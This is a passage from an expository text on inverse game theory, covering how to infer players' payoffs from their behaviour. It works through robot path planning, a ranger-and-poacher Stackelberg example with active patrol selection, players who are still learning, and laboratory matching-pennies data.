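Players may also choose whole paths instead of single actions. In Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, a robot and four other agents each have to cross to the opposite side of a circle 4 meters in radius. If they all took the shortest path, they would collide in the middle.

The method represents each agent's mixed strategy as a set of possible paths with a weight on each. A neural network first learns how an agent would move if nobody else were there. A second network learns how costly each pair of paths is, for example because they pass too close together. In equilibrium, an agent's probability of taking a path is proportional to

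(probability of taking it when alone) · exp(−expected cost given the others' paths).

This model attributes variation to habit instead of a taste for variety. An agent varies its path because it already tended to, and it avoids paths that have become worse.

Sun and colleagues trained the method on 50 simulated crossings. In tests, the robot collided in 1 percent of trials, or 2 percent when its measurements of the other agents' positions were noisy. A robot that knew the other agents' true cost functions never collided. A robot that had learned only how agents move alone collided in 8 percent of trials, and one that ignored the other agents' safety collided in 17 percent.

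Unlike the agents in Liao and Virk's simulations, these agents didn't follow the model being fitted, which makes the test more demanding. They didn't play mixed strategies either, because their control program calculated a definite path for each agent. Paths differed between crossings because each agent's starting point and the weight it put on safety were redrawn each time. The first section classifies this as changing tastes, but the method treated it as a mixed strategy and still guided the robot well. The tests measured collisions and costs to the robot, so they don't show whether the learned costs matched the agents' preferences.

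### Why watching one pair of strategies can fail

Most of these methods assume that the observer watches players who have already settled into an equilibrium. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show that observers who see only equilibrium play can be unable to act well, however long they watch. The paper studies Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader tries to infer the follower's payoffs. The inference is judged by taking the leader's best strategy under the inferred payoffs and measuring how much worse it does against the real follower than the best strategy available.

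Their proof uses a game with two actions for each player, illustrated here with a ranger and a poacher. The ranger patrols either the river or the road, and the poacher decides each day whether to hunt or stay home. One kind of poacher hunts by the river and another by the road, and the ranger doesn't know which kind she faces. If she patrols the river with probability q, then for the river poacher staying home is worth q − 0.5 more than hunting, and for the road poacher it is worth 0.5 − q more. Both kinds choose by the logit formula with η = 2.

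When the ranger splits her patrols evenly, both kinds of poacher stay home exactly half the time, so she can't tell which kind she is dealing with, however many days of records she has. If she then patrols only the river, a poacher who hunts there stays home 73 percent of the time, and one who hunts by the road stays home 27 percent of the time. Under the even split, either kind stays home 23 percentage points less often than under the best patrol against him, and every other schedule has a larger shortfall against one of them.

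Another patrol schedule would also fail to distinguish some followers. Bergerault and colleagues prove that for any fixed strategy the leader uses while watching, there are two followers she can't tell apart who call for different responses. So the ambiguity of a feasible payoff set can keep her from choosing the right response.

The remedy is to change what the follower responds to. If the ranger patrols only the river for eleven days, whether the poacher mostly stays home or mostly hunts will reveal which kind he is about 95 percent of the time. The observer who couldn't tell what Column's actions were worth against each of Row's could solve that problem the same way if he controlled Row.

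### Choosing what to try next

In larger games, the leader has to decide which strategies to try. After each response, the method of Bergerault and colleagues estimates the follower's payoffs by finding the weights that make all the responses so far most probable. It then picks the strategy for which the follower's response should be most informative about the weights that are still uncertain.

In one of their simulations, only one of the leader's actions affects the follower's payoffs, so the follower's responses to the others are uninformative. That action earns the leader 0.88 on average, while the others always earn 0.75. A leader who wrongly believed that the follower had no preference would expect only 0.5 from that action, so they would avoid it and never discover the mistake. The active method learned quickly. Methods that chose strategies at random did worse, especially when many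 actions were uninformative.

In theory, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of responses observed, so halving the loss takes four times as many responses. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can beat that rate in the hardest games. But the guarantee requires a preliminary round of sampling whose length grows exponentially with η and the size of the payoffs.

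They also simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark built from recorded elephant movements. The ranger chose among 23 patrol schedules and the poacher among 23 places to hunt. The simulated poacher cared about how many animals a place had, and full patrol coverage removed two thirds of its value to him. He chose according to the logit formula, with an η of about 2.2. With these figures, the formula for the preliminary round gives roughly 100,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment used 1,600 in total, so its results are encouraging but the theorem doesn't explain them.

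On the ranger's original task, the active method did about as well as the best method that learned from a fixed expert, even though the expert played an ideal strategy that the active method didn't have. The active method had a clearer advantage when the rangers' goals changed, for example to protecting other parts of the park. Bergerault and colleagues tested this on ten new goals, chosen to be as different as possible, without collecting more data. Observing the poacher's responses to many kinds of patrol makes it easier to predict how he will respond to a new one.

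This follower responds to each day's patrol as if it were the only one and never tries to mislead anyone. A real poacher who knew that the rangers were studying him might bluff by visiting poor sites for a while, as the collector in the theory section might bid on pieces she doesn't want. The method would then infer that he preferred those sites and send the patrols to the wrong place. Trying more patrol schedules wouldn't help if he bluffed against all of them.

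### People who are still learning

A different problem arises when a player is still learning what her options are worth. Liao and Virk both treat the rounds as independent draws from one fixed equilibrium, but this player chooses differently in the tenth round than in the first. Her early choices are neither mistakes nor evidence of settled preferences.

Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0. A player starts with equal estimates of the two. After each round she learns what both would have paid and moves her estimates a tenth of the way toward those payoffs. She chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula, with a β of 3, to her current estimates. She picks the better option 50 percent of the time in the first round, 93 percent in the twentieth, and 82 percent on average across all twenty. An observer who knew β but ignored the learning would estimate the gap in value as 0.5, half its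 true size.

He could do better by modeling how she learns. He could then infer how she learns from how fast her choices change, and what she prefers from the level they approach. *DIML*, a 2026 method by An and Du that Bergerault and colleagues mention, uses the behavior of several agents while they learn. But modeling the learning requires another assumption about the person. If her choices level off at 80 percent, she may have a weak preference, she may have stopped learning too early, or she may have an opponent and have reached the mixture she wants.

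### Simulated players and real ones

All the tests in this section used simulated players. The Lobéké simulation took its animals from real records, but its poachers were simulated. Sun and colleagues plan to try their method on recordings of human movement. In most of the other tests, the simulated players followed the same equations that the method solved. Such tests check the mathematics and the programming, but they can't show whether people follow those equations, and the laboratory games described earlier suggest that many don't.

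Those games can still test the central idea of varying the opponent. The Virginia students played three versions of matching pennies in which Column's payoffs stayed the same. Row players chose Top 8, 48 and 96 percent of the time, and Column players chose Right 20, 52 and 84 percent of the time. Under the logit formula, Column's log odds of choosing Right should rise in a straight line with how often Row chooses Top, and they nearly do. The fitted line implies that Column gains about 1.1 times as much from answering Top correctly as from answering Bottom correctly, when the true ratio is 1. An observer who assumed exact equilibrium and used one version at a time would estimate this ratio as 1/24 from the version with the large prize for Row and 11.5 from the version with the small one.

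The same calculation for the Tsinghua students gives a ratio of about 1.2. These figures are rough because there were only 25 Virginia students in each role and two versions of the game at Tsinghua. The slopes of the two lines differ by a factor of more than four. If the observer assumed the same η for both groups, he would conclude that the Tsinghua students had over four times as much to gain, although the payoff tables were the same. As in the simulations by Virk and colleagues, relative payoffs are easier to recover than their scale.

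The method works here because the Row players weren't in exact equilibrium. If they had been, Row's choices would have been the same in every version and no line could have fitted Column's choices. Penalty kicks would be a harder test with skilled players. A camera can record what both the kicker and the goalkeeper do, but it can't record what a tennis returner expects. Researchers could then compare the inferred payoffs with the scoring rates.
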